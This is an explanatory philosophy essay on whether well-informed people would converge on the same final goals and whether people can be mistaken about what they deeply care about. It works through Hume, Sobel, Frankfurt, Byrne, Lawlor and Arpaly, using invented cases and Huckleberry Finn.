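# Do well-informed people converge on the same life goals, and can people be mistaken about what they deeply care about?

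## What are the two questions, and what is a final goal?

Philosophers have long asked whether people disagree about how to live only because they reason badly or lack knowledge, or whether some disagreement would remain however much they knew and thought. The question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A related question is whether someone can be wrong about what they most deeply care about, and not just about how to get it. Both questions matter to defenders of full-information accounts, which define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed, because they have to say what the informed person would want.

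Suppose two friends, Mara and Tom, trained as doctors together. At forty, each is offered a post at a malaria clinic abroad. Mara accepts. Tom stays in his hometown, where he sees patients, raises two children and plays the cello in an amateur quartet. After years of arguing about it, they agree on the facts: how many children the clinic treats, what the work does to a marriage, and how little one more doctor adds in Tom's town. Neither can name anything the other has overlooked.

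The question of convergence is whether Mara and Tom would come to want the same things for their own sake if they kept learning and made no mistakes in reasoning. The question of error is whether Tom could have all the facts right and still be wrong about his goal. He might misread himself, believing that he lives for music when he really wants applause. Or he might know that he lives for music, and be mistaken to do so. Errors of awareness, such as holding a false belief about malaria or never picturing life abroad, are different and less puzzling, and nobody doubts that people make them.

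### Final goals, caring and life goals

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something they want as a means to something else, as Tom wants new strings in order to play. A goal can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. When someone who wants to be tolerant refrains from yelling at a drunk in the street, the restraint is an instance of tolerance rather than a means to it. The entry calls the desire for such an instance a "realizer" desire.

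These distinctions matter for Mara and Tom because much visible disagreement is only about means or instances. Perhaps both ultimately want to be of use to people who depend on them, and have picked different people. Agreement can also mislead. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will come to agree about what makes the future good, point out that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences do will both recommend good physical health, though neither values it for its own sake. They would stop agreeing once they had all the health they could use and turned to what they wanted it for.

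A person can want something for its own sake and still not care about it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this contrast central to his work. Quinn's review of Frankfurt's book *The Reasons of Love* repeats a simple example, in which Frankfurt wants an ice cream cone just for the pleasure of eating it, but the ice cream isn't important to him. For Frankfurt, to care about something is to endorse one's own desire for it, wanting that desire to last and to move one to act.

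Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, describes a father who loves his son and suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill him. The desire is real, but the father recoils from it, and killing his son is not one of his goals. Frankfurt denies that the father has even a weak reason to act on the desire, because a desire alone does not give a person a reason. "What it gives him is a problem", Frankfurt writes, namely whether to accept the desire or disown it.

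Not everyone accepts that caring requires the ability to reflect on one's own desires, which would mean that animals cannot care. *Five Theses About Caring* defends the view that animals can care and that caring cannot be reduced to desire, belief or emotion. Agnieszka Jaworska, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes caring about someone as a combination of acting for their welfare, feeling fear when they are in danger and relief when they are safe, and noticing how they are getting on. If she is right, caring is a pattern of conduct and feeling spread over years, and a person could plausibly misdescribe their own.

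A life goal is narrower still. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on ethics without moral realism, defined it in 2022 as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset". "Terminal" means final. A person with this mindset tries to keep the objective from slipping away, pursues it in all of life, not only during working hours, and looks for better ways to reach it, including changes to their own skills or psychology. The definition includes "successfully" because people can deceive themselves, working hard to keep believing that they care about something while in fact serving ordinary needs.

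Gloor contrasts life goals with life plans, which people pursue without that mindset and usually to meet some need. An academic career, for example, may meet needs for status and intellectual stimulation. One of Gloor's examples could describe Tom at work: a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives on the ward but never asks which career would save the most, or whether to give money to the global poor. Tom could still have a life goal as a father, since Gloor counts being a good parent as a possible life goal, in which the aim is to live up to a role from day to day rather than to maximize a score. A change of life plan looks like personal development, while people who lose a life goal may say afterwards that their past self feels like a stranger. The line between life plans and life goals is blurred, and many people manage without any life goals.

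This definition creates a problem, because if people guard their life goals against change, Mara might refuse the reflection that would lead her and Tom to agree. Gloor answers that a life goal can include consent to certain kinds of change. Mara may welcome a revision that comes from honest argument but resist one that comes from exhaustion. Someone can even adopt as their life goal whatever they would settle on after long reflection under good conditions, which gives them good reason to keep listening to arguments.

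### What would count as convergence

If Mara and Tom do come to agree, we still have to ask what they agree about. The most careful treatment is David Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), a reply to the philosopher Michael Smith, who had argued that fully rational people would converge in their desires.

People converge in a weak sense when they agree about what each person has reason to do. Mara and Tom might both accept that Mara has reason to go and Tom has reason to stay. Sobel notes that people can agree in this way however much their desires differ, so such agreement does not show that their goals have converged.

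A stronger sense of convergence requires people to share the same kind of goal. Sobel illustrates this with a cake. If Mara and Tom both want Mara to have the larger slice, they want the same state of the world, but only Mara wants the slice for herself. If each wants the larger slice for themselves, their desires have the same *de se* content (content about oneself), although both desires can't be satisfied. Smith has this second kind of sameness in mind. If every rational person wanted only their own pleasure, they would converge completely in this sense but could still come into conflict.

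Whether two people share a goal also depends on how broadly we describe it. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they may both merely want to hear some music. Sobel calls specific agreement thick and broad agreement thin. Thin agreement is easy to find, since perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life and avoid mistakes. Sobel worries that a defender of convergence who has not fixed the level of description could answer each apparent disagreement by switching to a thinner goal. For Mara and Tom, "a good life" is far too thin, because they disagree about what a good life is. A meaningful shared goal would have to be specific enough to bear on the choice between their two lives, though it need not lead both of them to the same one, since Tom has children and Mara has none.

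Convergence might cover all final goals, most of them, or only a few, such as avoiding pain. It might hold only among humans, who share a biology and much of their upbringing, or among all possible reasoners, however strange their starting points. Smith's view requires convergence among all possible reasoners. Agreement among actual humans would not be enough, because counting them would be, in Sobel's words, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". The claim about humans is easier to defend and may be all that someone wondering about human life goals wants to know, but it would leave open whether reason or shared biology had produced the agreement.

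People could converge on goals that are not good. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, make goodness a separate condition. They ask about "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power form a correct view of what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. These people must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who wants to help the poor and thinks this is best does not qualify if she would carry on unchanged after learning otherwise. Two people who both want whatever is best share a goal, but it has little content until they agree on what is best.

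### Rationality without required goals

How interesting the convergence thesis is depends on what "rational" means in it. If people count as rational only when they have the right goals, the thesis is true by definition. For example, if being rational includes caring about distant strangers, then all rational people care about distant strangers, and Tom's staying at home shows only that he isn't rational in this sense. We learn nothing about people from this definition, because it only turns the dispute over whether Tom is making a mistake into a dispute over whether to call him irrational.

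The thesis has content only if the standard of rationality is procedural. Procedural rationality means reasoning well from the beliefs and desires one has, with no final goal required in advance. It includes finding effective means. On the account Sobel takes from Smith and the philosopher Bernard Williams, a good reasoner also imagines the options adequately and works out what an aim amounts to in practice. For example, someone who wants an entertaining evening must decide what would be entertaining. Smith adds that the reasoner should not be depressed or apathetic, and should care whether their desires are coherent and justified.

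However, good reasoning can start from bad information. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Derek Parfit (2001) imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to jump. The question of convergence is therefore about people who reason well, have no false beliefs, and have every relevant true belief. This is a demanding idealisation, an imagined improvement of a person used to ask what they would then want. Sobel, among others, suspects that the notion has conceptual problems.

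The debate draws on two broad positions about morality and reasons. One is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or believes. If it is correct, "Tom ought to have gone" could be true even if Tom never felt any desire to go.

On the Humean view, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, a person's reasons depend on their own desires, so people who reason equally well may have different reasons. These reasons need not be selfish. Chappell notes in *Parfit's Ethics* that, on views of this type, people may care about more than their own interests and may not even care about those.

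Parfit rejected the Humean view, which traces every reason back to a desire. He thought the deepest disagreement was about reasons for having aims. In his view, the facts that make an aim worth achieving give people reason to adopt it, so a person can be mistaken in caring about something. Such mistakes are much harder to explain on the Humean view.

### Four combinations of answers

The answer to one question does not settle the other, and all four combinations of answers are coherent. Even if everyone would agree on the same life goals in the end, it would not follow that those who disagree now are mistaken about what they deeply care about, nor would a lack of eventual agreement mean that nobody can be mistaken.

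Suppose first that suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, and that everyone who reflects long and clearly enough comes to care about relieving it. Then people converge, and they can also be mistaken. Tom, who knows the facts about malaria and remains unmoved, is wrong now and would agree that he was wrong if he reflected enough.

Convergence without error is the odder pairing, but Frankfurt comes close to it. According to Quinn, he holds that what people care about overlaps a good deal, since they share a common nature and live in much the same basic circumstances, and also that no proof could fully justify any way of living. Imagine, then, that shared biology led every informed person to put family first. Someone who did not would be unusual, like a person who dislikes sweet food, but there would be no fact that they had got wrong. (Frankfurt himself does not rule out error altogether.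 He advises people to find out what they really care about, which would be idle advice if nobody could miss it. For a clean "no", one has to add that people always know their own goals.)

In the reverse case, people can be mistaken about their goals but don't all converge on the same ones. This is perhaps the closest to common sense. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, describes a view in which the values a person would hold if perfectly wise and informed are "here for me to discover", with a definite answer for each person and no guarantee that the answers match. Tom may believe that music matters most to him when his children actually do. He is then mistaken, but Mara can't correct him by examining what she herself cares about, because her answer is different.

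Finally, people might neither converge on the same goals nor be mistaken about their own. Gloor also describes the view that people have to create their values, because reflection that stays open to everything may never reach a conclusion on its own. On that view, Tom settled his goal when he committed himself to his children, while Mara committed herself to something else. Before Tom made that commitment, there was nothing for him to be mistaken about. Gloor thinks the truth is somewhere between discovering values and creating them, in which case Tom could be mistaken about some of his goals and free to decide on others.

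## Which mistakes about goals can better information correct?

If Tom is wrong to stay in his hometown, someone should be able to identify his mistake. Most mistakes about what to pursue are about facts, options or consequences, and people can correct them without giving up anything they want for its own sake. To see why some are harder to classify, it helps to consider different mistakes in the same life.

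Nadia is nineteen and has planned her life around becoming a concert pianist. She practises six hours a day, has turned down a place to study engineering, and sees little of her family. In the simplest version of her story, she wants to play the great piano works in public for its own sake, and the rest of the plan is a means to that.

### False beliefs about means

The classic account is in *Of the will and direct passions*, a part of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume uses "passion" for both desires and emotions, and he thinks a passion can be unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a belief that something exists when it does not, or the person acting on it may choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he says, the judgment is strictly what is unreasonable, not the passion. People lose the desire as soon as they see their error. For example, Hume wants a fruit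 because he expects it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases".

Nadia believes that a concert career starts with winning an international competition, so she spends three years practicing the same four pieces for competitions. Then an agent shows her that most recent winners had few bookings after their first season, and that the people who book concerts want pianists who know a lot of music. She stops entering competitions and learns new pieces. The information changes only how she pursues her final goal, a concert career.

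Even a simple mistake can be described in two ways. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. Williams thinks the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief if he did. We could say that he wants to drink what is in this bottle, a desire that depends on the false belief and disappears when he learns the truth. Or we could say that he wants to drink gin and is mistaken only about how to satisfy that desire. The choice hardly matters here, since once he learns the truth he won't drink the petrol either way. It matters more when someone has built her life around what she wants, because the first description implies that she loses a goal when she discovers her mistake, and the second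 that she keeps it.

### Options nobody had thought of

In another version, Nadia has considered only two careers in music, soloist and teacher. At a summer festival she hears a pianist who works only with singers, and learns that this can be a full career. It would let her play in public, and she has a much better chance of succeeding at it, so she switches. Again she keeps her final goal and takes a better route to it. But here she had no belief about working with singers, whereas in the earlier version she had a false belief about competitions.

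Decision theorists distinguish between ruling out a known possibility and discovering a new one. In the standard Bayesian account of learning, a person starts with a complete list of possibilities, gives each a probability, and rules out those that the evidence excludes. Suppose Nadia gives a probability of 0.1 to becoming a soloist, 0.6 to teaching and 0.3 to leaving music. If she learns that she will never be a soloist, she divides the other two figures by 0.9 and gets two-thirds for teaching and one-third for leaving music. She can do this because becoming a soloist was already on her list. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that discovering a new possibility changes the list itself. A career with singers was missing from Nadia's list, so she had not given it any probability, even zero, and her three figures already added up to 1.

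In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed that when a new outcome comes to light, people should scale down all the old probabilities in the same proportion. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably weighed the chances of reaching India, turning back or drowning, but could not have included the discovery of a new continent. The rule does not determine the new outcome's probability, but if Nadia gives the career with singers 0.2, her old figures become 0.08, 0.48 and 0.24, and teaching is still twice as likely as leaving music.

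New options and new outcomes add to the list of possible states in different ways. Karni and Vierø define a state of the world by the outcome each action would have. If Nadia has two actions (entering competitions or taking a teaching post) and two outcomes (a life with concerts or one without), there are 2² = 4 states. Adding the option of working with singers makes 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two, according to whether that work would bring her concerts. If she had instead learned of a third outcome, such as a disorder that takes away a pianist's control of her fingers, there would be 3² = 9 states, the four old ones and five new ones.

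Sometimes people know about an action and an outcome but don't know that one causes the other. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors' goal of healthy patients was the same before and after anyone understood the connection.

Steele and Stefánsson deny that the scaling rule holds in general, because a new idea can bear on one old possibility more than on another. If Nadia thinks for the first time that juries might favour their own pupils, she should consider a solo career less likely, but she has no reason to think worse of her chances as a teacher. The rule has no agreed replacement. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the orthodox Bayesian account can handle such discoveries, while Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision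 and belief extension*, wants a theory of how people revise the list of possibilities before any rule about the probabilities.

All of this concerns belief, while the theorists' claims about desire are mostly assumptions. Karni and Vierø assume that a person's ranking of gambles over the old outcomes stays the same as their awareness grows, so if Nadia preferred a sure teaching post to a one-in-ten chance of a solo career before the festival, she still does afterward. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, likewise take people's ends as given. The theory can therefore explain how a discovery improves a plan, but it can't show that discoveries don't change people's existing goals, because it assumes this.

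Real discoveries might also change final goals. At the festival, Nadia might hear a new piece by a composer her own age and go home wanting to write music, no longer much interested in performing it. She would have learned that such a life is open to her, and she would also have acquired a new final goal. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, consider people who expect something like this, such as a couple deciding whether to have a child. They advise asking how someone with the same preferences and beliefs, but more aware, would judge the outcome. If the experience would also change a person's basic values, they advise deferring only to future selves who are more enlightened. That seems sensible, but Nadia would then have to decide whether her composing self or her performing self is more enlightened, and she can't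 settle that by learning about more careers.

### Knowing a fact without picturing it

Nadia has always known that soloists spend much of the year in hotels. Then she spends a month on tour with an older pianist, eating alone at eleven at night and phoning home from airports. She gives up the solo plan and joins a trio based in one city, though she has learned hardly any new facts. If she always wanted company for its own sake, she has kept all her final goals and weighed two of them more accurately. If the month has left her with no wish to play in public, she has lost one of those goals. Williams allows for both results, since imagining something concretely can remove a desire or create one.

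In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a similar case, one of eight in which a person's present attitudes seem mistaken by that person's own standards. Denny knows that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation would be expected to save several lives, but he is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. In a contrasting case, Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't bring himself to want to do it, but he would if he could step back and think dispassionately.

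Denny and Ernesto both know the relevant facts, but Denny needs to feel more and Ernesto needs to feel less. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy." He could say that both men know something they haven't fully taken in. I think that is right about Ernesto, who presumably wants to live. Denny's case is harder because what he wants may depend on whether he pictures the children or forty years of evenings at the piano more vividly. Asking him to imagine both equally well is fair, but it does not tell him how much each should count.

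### Preferences that cannot all stand

Suppose Nadia prefers a solo career to a place in a trio because it is grander, and the trio to a teaching post near her family because it means more concerts. But she prefers the teaching post to a solo career because she misses her sister. Each preference makes sense alone, but together they form a circle. If she starts with the teaching post and pays a little for each change she prefers, she moves to the trio, then to the solo career, then back to teaching, poorer than when she began. Carlsmith gives the example of Francene, who does the same with holidays in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

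Nadia can learn that her preferences are circular, and she will probably want to change them. Reversing any one of the three would break the circle, but each reversal puts a different life at the top: the trio if she reverses the first, teaching if she reverses the second, and the solo career if she reverses the third. Her final goals (grandeur, concerts, her sister) may all survive, but how much each counts against the others will change, and discovering the circle does not determine the new weights.

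Contradictory judgments raise the same difficulty. Giovanni, also from Carlsmith's list, thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it permissible to buy a suit when the money could save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two. If he had to give up one of these judgments, it would be the third. Someone else might keep the third and stop buying suits. Cindy wants to raise the average level of well-being, but she would switch to raising the total if she saw more of what her view implies. For example, it implies that adding miserable people to a world improves it if everyone already there is even more miserable. She would have learned something about her principle, but another person could learn the same thing and accept the consequence.

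### Goals whose object does not exist

In another version, Nadia's teacher has told her that he studied with a pupil of a pupil of Franz Liszt, and she wants above all to carry on that line. Then she finds out that he made it up. This is Hume's case of a passion founded on something that does not exist. No other means would achieve her goal, because there is no line to carry on. She might give up the piano, or decide that she cares about Liszt's style, which she can learn elsewhere, or about her teacher's own way of playing, whatever its origin. Whichever she chooses, learning a plain fact has changed her final goal.

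Richard Ngo's 2022 essay *Science-informed normativity* covers larger cases, in which people who come to understand the world better find that something they valued doesn't exist as they had understood it. Someone who no longer believes in souls can't sensibly keep caring about people's souls. An egoist who accepts Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree no longer has a single future self to look after. Ngo expects a reasonable egoist to start caring somewhat about anyone who is partly the same person as them, which could bring their values significantly closer to those of someone who cares about everyone's pleasure.

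Such corrections can also make people's goals diverge. Ngo imagines two people who both refuse to coerce others, and who come to think of themselves as made up of many parts that want different things. One decides that using guilt to force oneself to behave well is also coercion, and does it less. The other still objects only to coercing other people. Ngo doubts that there is a single reasonable answer. If he is right, two people can start with nearly the same goal, learn the same truth and end up with goals that differ more than before.

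### Motives a person would disown

Nadia might find an old diary and realise that she took up the piano to outshine her brother, and that this is still why she practises. If she is ashamed of this and stops playing, the piano was a means to beating him, and she has given up both the means and the end. But she may find that she has come to love playing for its own sake, in which case she keeps her final goal and loses only a motive. She can't learn from the diary which is true, since people often begin something for a poor reason and continue for a better one.

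Carlsmith's Betty is in a similar position. She feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in. People can hide such motives from themselves, so Betty may need information about her own mind. Harriet, another of Carlsmith's examples, does not need such information, because she already knows she has a sadistic wish for a co-worker to fail and wishes she did not have it. Carlsmith asks why the second wish should take priority, given that both are desires. Frankfurt would answer that Harriet does not care about her co-worker's failure, because she does not endorse wanting it. That answer relies on a view about which desires reflect what a person cares about, and more facts about the co-worker would not support it.

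### Did the goal change, or only the route?

These cases suggest a test. A correction has changed only the person's means if it better serves the final goal they would have stated beforehand. Nadia easily passes this test when she stops entering competitions or starts working with singers, because she still wants to play in public and is now more likely to do so. She fails it when she takes up composing and loses interest in performing, because that change doesn't serve her earlier goal.

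Suppose Nadia has none of these mistakes left to correct. She knows how few of her classmates will make a living from concerts, she has considered other careers, and she has been on tour. Her preferences are consistent, the music she loves is real, and she is not ashamed of any of her motives. She still wants to play in public more than anything else. Hume would say that reason can neither justify nor condemn her goal, just as he saw nothing unreasonable in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Anyone who thinks Nadia is still mistaken must say either that she misreads what she wants or, with Parfit, that the facts about such a life give her reason to want something else.

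The test works less well when the goal is vague, because it becomes too easy to pass. If Nadia leaves music for medicine, a friend can say that she wanted a worthwhile life all along and has found a better route to it. This is the move to thinner goals that worried Sobel. Asking for the goal in her own earlier words helps, but people rarely have exact words ready. If she had said "a life in music", choosing between the trio and the solo career would partly involve working out what such a life is. Williams counts this as ordinary deliberation, and it is not quite a choice of means or a change of goal.

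A correction can fail the test even when it corrects a factual mistake. Nadia was plainly mistaken in thinking that the line of pupils she wanted to continue had existed, but nothing she does could serve that goal. Carlsmith thinks only one of his eight cases straightforwardly fits the pattern of a mistake about means. In it, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, not knowing that Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. Even here, the answer depends on how his goal is worded, as it did with the gin. If Alfred wants to make a conscious animal happy, he should find a real puppy, but if he wants Doggo in particular to be happy, he can't achieve his goal.

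The hardest cases are those in which nobody can say which part is the means and which is the end. Gloor calls some life goals "ill-inspired", such as that of a woman with agoraphobia, a fear of being away from safe places, whose goal centres on happy moments close to her house. She seems to have mistaken a way of coping for what she wants. But Gloor finds it hard to say exactly what makes a goal unhealthily limiting. The heroine of the film *Kill Bill* arranges her life around revenge, which seems unhealthy, though the man she is hunting shot her and killed people she loved. Some people might also think it unhealthy to be content to die of old age.

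Gloor suggests that whether a goal is instrumental or final can depend on how the person sees it. For example, two people may live in much the same way, though one values a relationship for the happiness it brings and the other values the relationship itself. He leans heavily towards respecting people's life goals as they are. He is more doubtful about doing so when someone has not thought through the alternatives, could not explain why others would warn against the goal, and suffers because of it.

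Nadia could be such a case. Suppose she was a frightened child who felt safe only in the practice room. She now says that she loves the piano for itself, and she means it. If treatment for her anxiety left her bored by the piano, two descriptions would fit everything that happened to her. One is that she had wanted safety all along and had found a better way to get it. The other is that the treatment had taken away the thing she lived for.

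## Can people be wrong about what they already care about most?

If Nadia wanted safety all along, she was wrong about herself for years, however sincerely she said she loved the piano. This is a different mistake from caring about the wrong thing. Leon, for example, runs a charity that pays for cataract operations and says he lives to restore people's sight. If he really lives for admiration, he has misdescribed himself, whether or not admiration is worth living for.

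Frankfurt thinks people often misdescribe themselves, but he hardly allows that they can care about the wrong things. He says that once people know themselves and the things they love as well as they can, they have nothing else to get right. In his view, someone who loved suffering for its own sake would have a deformed will but would not have made an error. *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002), a critique of his position, replies that caring about something can keep people from seeing what is really important to them. Both sides can accept that people misdescribe what they care about.

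People can be wrong about what they care about most in more than one way. In *Desire and Meaning in Life*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly imagines David, who believes that being rich is all he wants, becomes rich, and is bitterly disappointed. He may have expected wealth to free him from worry, in which case he was wrong about wealth and not about himself. He may have wanted wealth for its own sake but overlooked how much he also wanted love. Or he may have wanted only the respect of the neighbours who sneered at him as a child, and mistaken wealth, a means to that respect, for his goal.

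### How do people know what they want?

People clearly have a special way of knowing their own desires. Jim, an office worker in Byrne's *Knowing What I Want*, does not have to watch himself walk to the kettle to learn that he wants tea. He is also unlikely to be wrong about it. Byrne separates these two points because a private way of finding something out may not be very reliable. If Jim said that he wanted to run the company, or to stay single forever, his colleagues might reasonably doubt him. They can trust him about tea because he drinks it and looks satisfied, but few life goals can be checked that quickly.

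One explanation of how people know their own minds is that they have an inner sense. John Locke compared the way we perceive our own minds to the way we perceive external things, and some later philosophers proposed an internal scanner that detects mental states. A scanner could miss a desire or mistake one for another, so on this view people can be wrong about what they care about. Byrne doubts that such a scanner exists. If people used a scanner for sensations and some other method for beliefs, the scanner could fail while the other method still worked. Someone with a broken scanner would know what she believed but could tell that her shin itched only by noticing that she was scratching it. Nobody like this seems to exist, which is evidence against an inner sense that works alongside another method, but weaker evidence against a single scanner for all mental states. Life goals would be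 hard to detect even with a good scanner, because what Leon cares about most depends on how he would feel and choose in many situations, most of which have never come up.

Byrne thinks people find out what they want by considering the options, much as they find out whether they believe it is raining by considering the weather. Someone who wonders whether he wants to eat at the Indian restaurant across the street considers the food, the décor and the short walk. Byrne's rule is that if an option is desirable, in the ordinary sense of pleasant or excellent, you should conclude that you want it. He uses "desirable" instead of "best" because a person can also want to go to the sushi bar, which is only second best. He can also choose the Indian restaurant as the least bad way to spend an evening with a bore, without wanting to go at all.

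This rule also sometimes fails. A man lying miserably on the sofa may know that a bike ride by the river would be lovely and still not want to go. Byrne thinks the man won't wrongly conclude that he wants to, because he notices that he intends to stay put even though staying has nothing to recommend it. Byrne considers the rule reliable because people mostly want what they find desirable. But it would not help much in Leon's case. Restoring sight is obviously desirable, so Leon concludes that he wants to do it, and he is probably right. He would conclude the same even if he wanted admiration far more. Leon may be wrong about which he wants more, and Byrne sets aside the question of how people know which of two things they prefer.

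Richard Moran also thinks people work out what they want by looking outward, but he thinks that answering the question settles what they want. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, illustrates Moran's view with the fear of unemployment. Someone who wonders whether she fears unemployment asks whether it is something to fear, weighs the reasons, and makes up her mind. If she can't say what she wants, she usually hasn't made up her mind yet. She might still learn from a therapist that she wants revenge, but if she sees no reason for revenge, she will know about the desire only as an outsider would. Webber (2016) objects that people can learn their desires through deliberation only if they already have another way of knowing them. That seems right for large decisions, since Leon can't sensibly decide what to live for without some idea of what he could bear to give up.

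Charles Taylor holds that putting a feeling into words partly makes it what it is. Someone could not want her pride back, for example, without some grasp of shame and dignity. If Taylor is right, sincerely saying what we care about both describes and shapes it, so Leon may become more like a man who lives for his patients by saying that he does. But saying so can't change why he refused, last year, to merge with a better-run charity. Taylor claims only that our understanding helps to shape a feeling, so a person can still be wrong about the part it hasn't shaped.

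Lawlor argues that people often infer what they want from evidence, much of it private. In her main example, Katherine is watching her small son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She doesn't know whether she wants a second child. Over the following weeks she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying "I think I want another" to see whether it feels right. If it does, and if wanting another child would explain why she keeps having these thoughts, she has some reason to believe that she wants one. She has more reason if she stops asking whether she wants another child and starts asking how to manage it. But she might notice that she always imagines a child exactly like her son, and realise that she wants to have him all over again.

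On this account, people can easily be wrong about what they care about, because they can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Arpaly agrees that we infer our desires, since a desire isn't an experience. A sleeping man, for example, still wants his father to be well. She describes two people who are wrong about their desires without deceiving themselves. Claire has taken so many economics classes that she believes everyone is selfish, including herself, until she swerves into a tree to avoid a child. Some hedonists would say that her original belief was right. Tonya is excited by invitations from the popular girls at school and thinks she wants to go to their parties, but she only wants to be invited.

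Many philosophers resist this view because people rarely notice themselves inferring what is in their own minds. Lawlor replies that an inference can be too quick to notice. The dispute hardly matters for a passing wish for tea, but inference seems the best explanation of how people know their life goals, because caring about something for years involves a pattern of conduct and feeling that nobody can take in at a glance.

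### Finding that one cannot do it

People sometimes learn what they care about by failing to do something they had decided to do. Suppose Tom accepts the post at the malaria clinic, says goodbye to his children, and finds at the airport that he can't bring himself to board the plane. Nothing physically prevents him from boarding, and he still believes that he ought to go. Frankfurt uses the term "volitional necessity" for such limits on what a person can bring himself to do. He thinks that love consists largely of these limits. People can't start or stop loving by deciding to, and they can't help treating the good of those they love as a reason to act. Frankfurt writes that the will is "a thing as real as any reality outside us". So what a person loves is a matter of fact, and he can be wrong about it.

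But Tom might just be afraid of flying, much as an addict may be unable to walk past a bar. Frankfurt answers that people submit to an addiction or a phobia against their will, while a person who loves wholeheartedly would not want to be free of the limits that love imposes. If Tom would gladly take a pill that let him board, he was probably afraid, but if he is horrified by the idea of a pill that made it easy to leave his children, he has learned how much they matter to him.

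This test is less useful for people with mixed feelings. Tom might want the pill on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. Frankfurt admits that people are often so conflicted that we can say only that part of them loves something and part does not. For simplicity, he assumes that lovers never waver, so his discussion leaves out many of the people who most need to know what they care about.

### Huckleberry Finn

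In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is a boy from slave-owning Missouri travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes he is wronging Jim's owner by helping Jim, and he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He despises himself for it, thinking he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit".

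Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that every reason Huck can think of is a reason to turn Jim in, and that he has only his feelings on the other side. If Huck worked out what he wanted by weighing reasons, as Moran suggests, he would conclude that he wanted to hand Jim over and would say so sincerely. Someone who watched him hesitate and then lie to the slave hunters would have a better idea than Huck of what he wanted.

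It is less clear that Huck is wrong about what he cares about. He knows he is fond of Jim, and his most obvious mistake is about morality. He is wrong about himself only if what he calls weakness is really a concern that matters more to him than doing what he thinks is right. Arpaly has argued elsewhere for something like this. According to Clarke's *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (2020), she thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person without realising it, and that his concern for Jim runs deeper than his racism.

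It is harder for Frankfurt to say this. Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim, but he is ashamed that he can't, as an addict might be ashamed of drinking. Frankfurt could reply that people can accept their motives without fully realizing it, and that Huck has done so with his concern for Jim. Arpaly does not need this reply, because she denies that people must endorse what they care about. She gives the example of Gilbert, whose love affair with a man adds meaning to his life even though he thinks such affairs are wrong and shallow. Her view seems more plausible here. If caring about something required endorsing it, Huck could stop caring about Jim just by taking what slave owners taught him more seriously.

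Clarke objects that both Bennett and Arpaly overlook the end of the book. Slave hunters have captured Jim, and Huck, who has said he would go to hell to free him, asks his friend Tom Sawyer for help. They could free Jim easily, but Tom wants an escape like those in adventure novels. For three weeks the boys keep Jim locked up with rats and snakes. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, and he hurts his teeth on it, which Huck thinks a great success. Clarke doubts that Huck ever saw Jim as a person. At the least, Huck's concern was narrower than the scene on the river suggests. He would not hand Jim over, but he would let him suffer for a game, and nobody could have learned both from the river scene alone.

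### A man who says he is an altruist

Leon's friends have noticed that he visits the clinics when journalists are there, and that he knows by heart where his charity ranks but has to look up how many patients can see a year after their operations. They also noticed that he was gloomy for a week when another charity announced it had found a cheaper method.

None of this shows that Leon doesn't care about blind people. Arpaly points out that someone who does good for its own sake will often enjoy it, and may then also do it for the enjoyment. Leon may have cared only about his patients at first and come to like the praise as well. His friends would have to see him choose between the two to find out which matters more to him. Suppose the other charity offers to take over his clinics, do twice as many operations for the same money, and remove his name from the buildings. If Leon is sad but agrees,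 his account of himself looks about right, but it looks wrong if he raises a new objection every time the last one is answered. A single refusal would prove little, since he might sincerely distrust the other charity.

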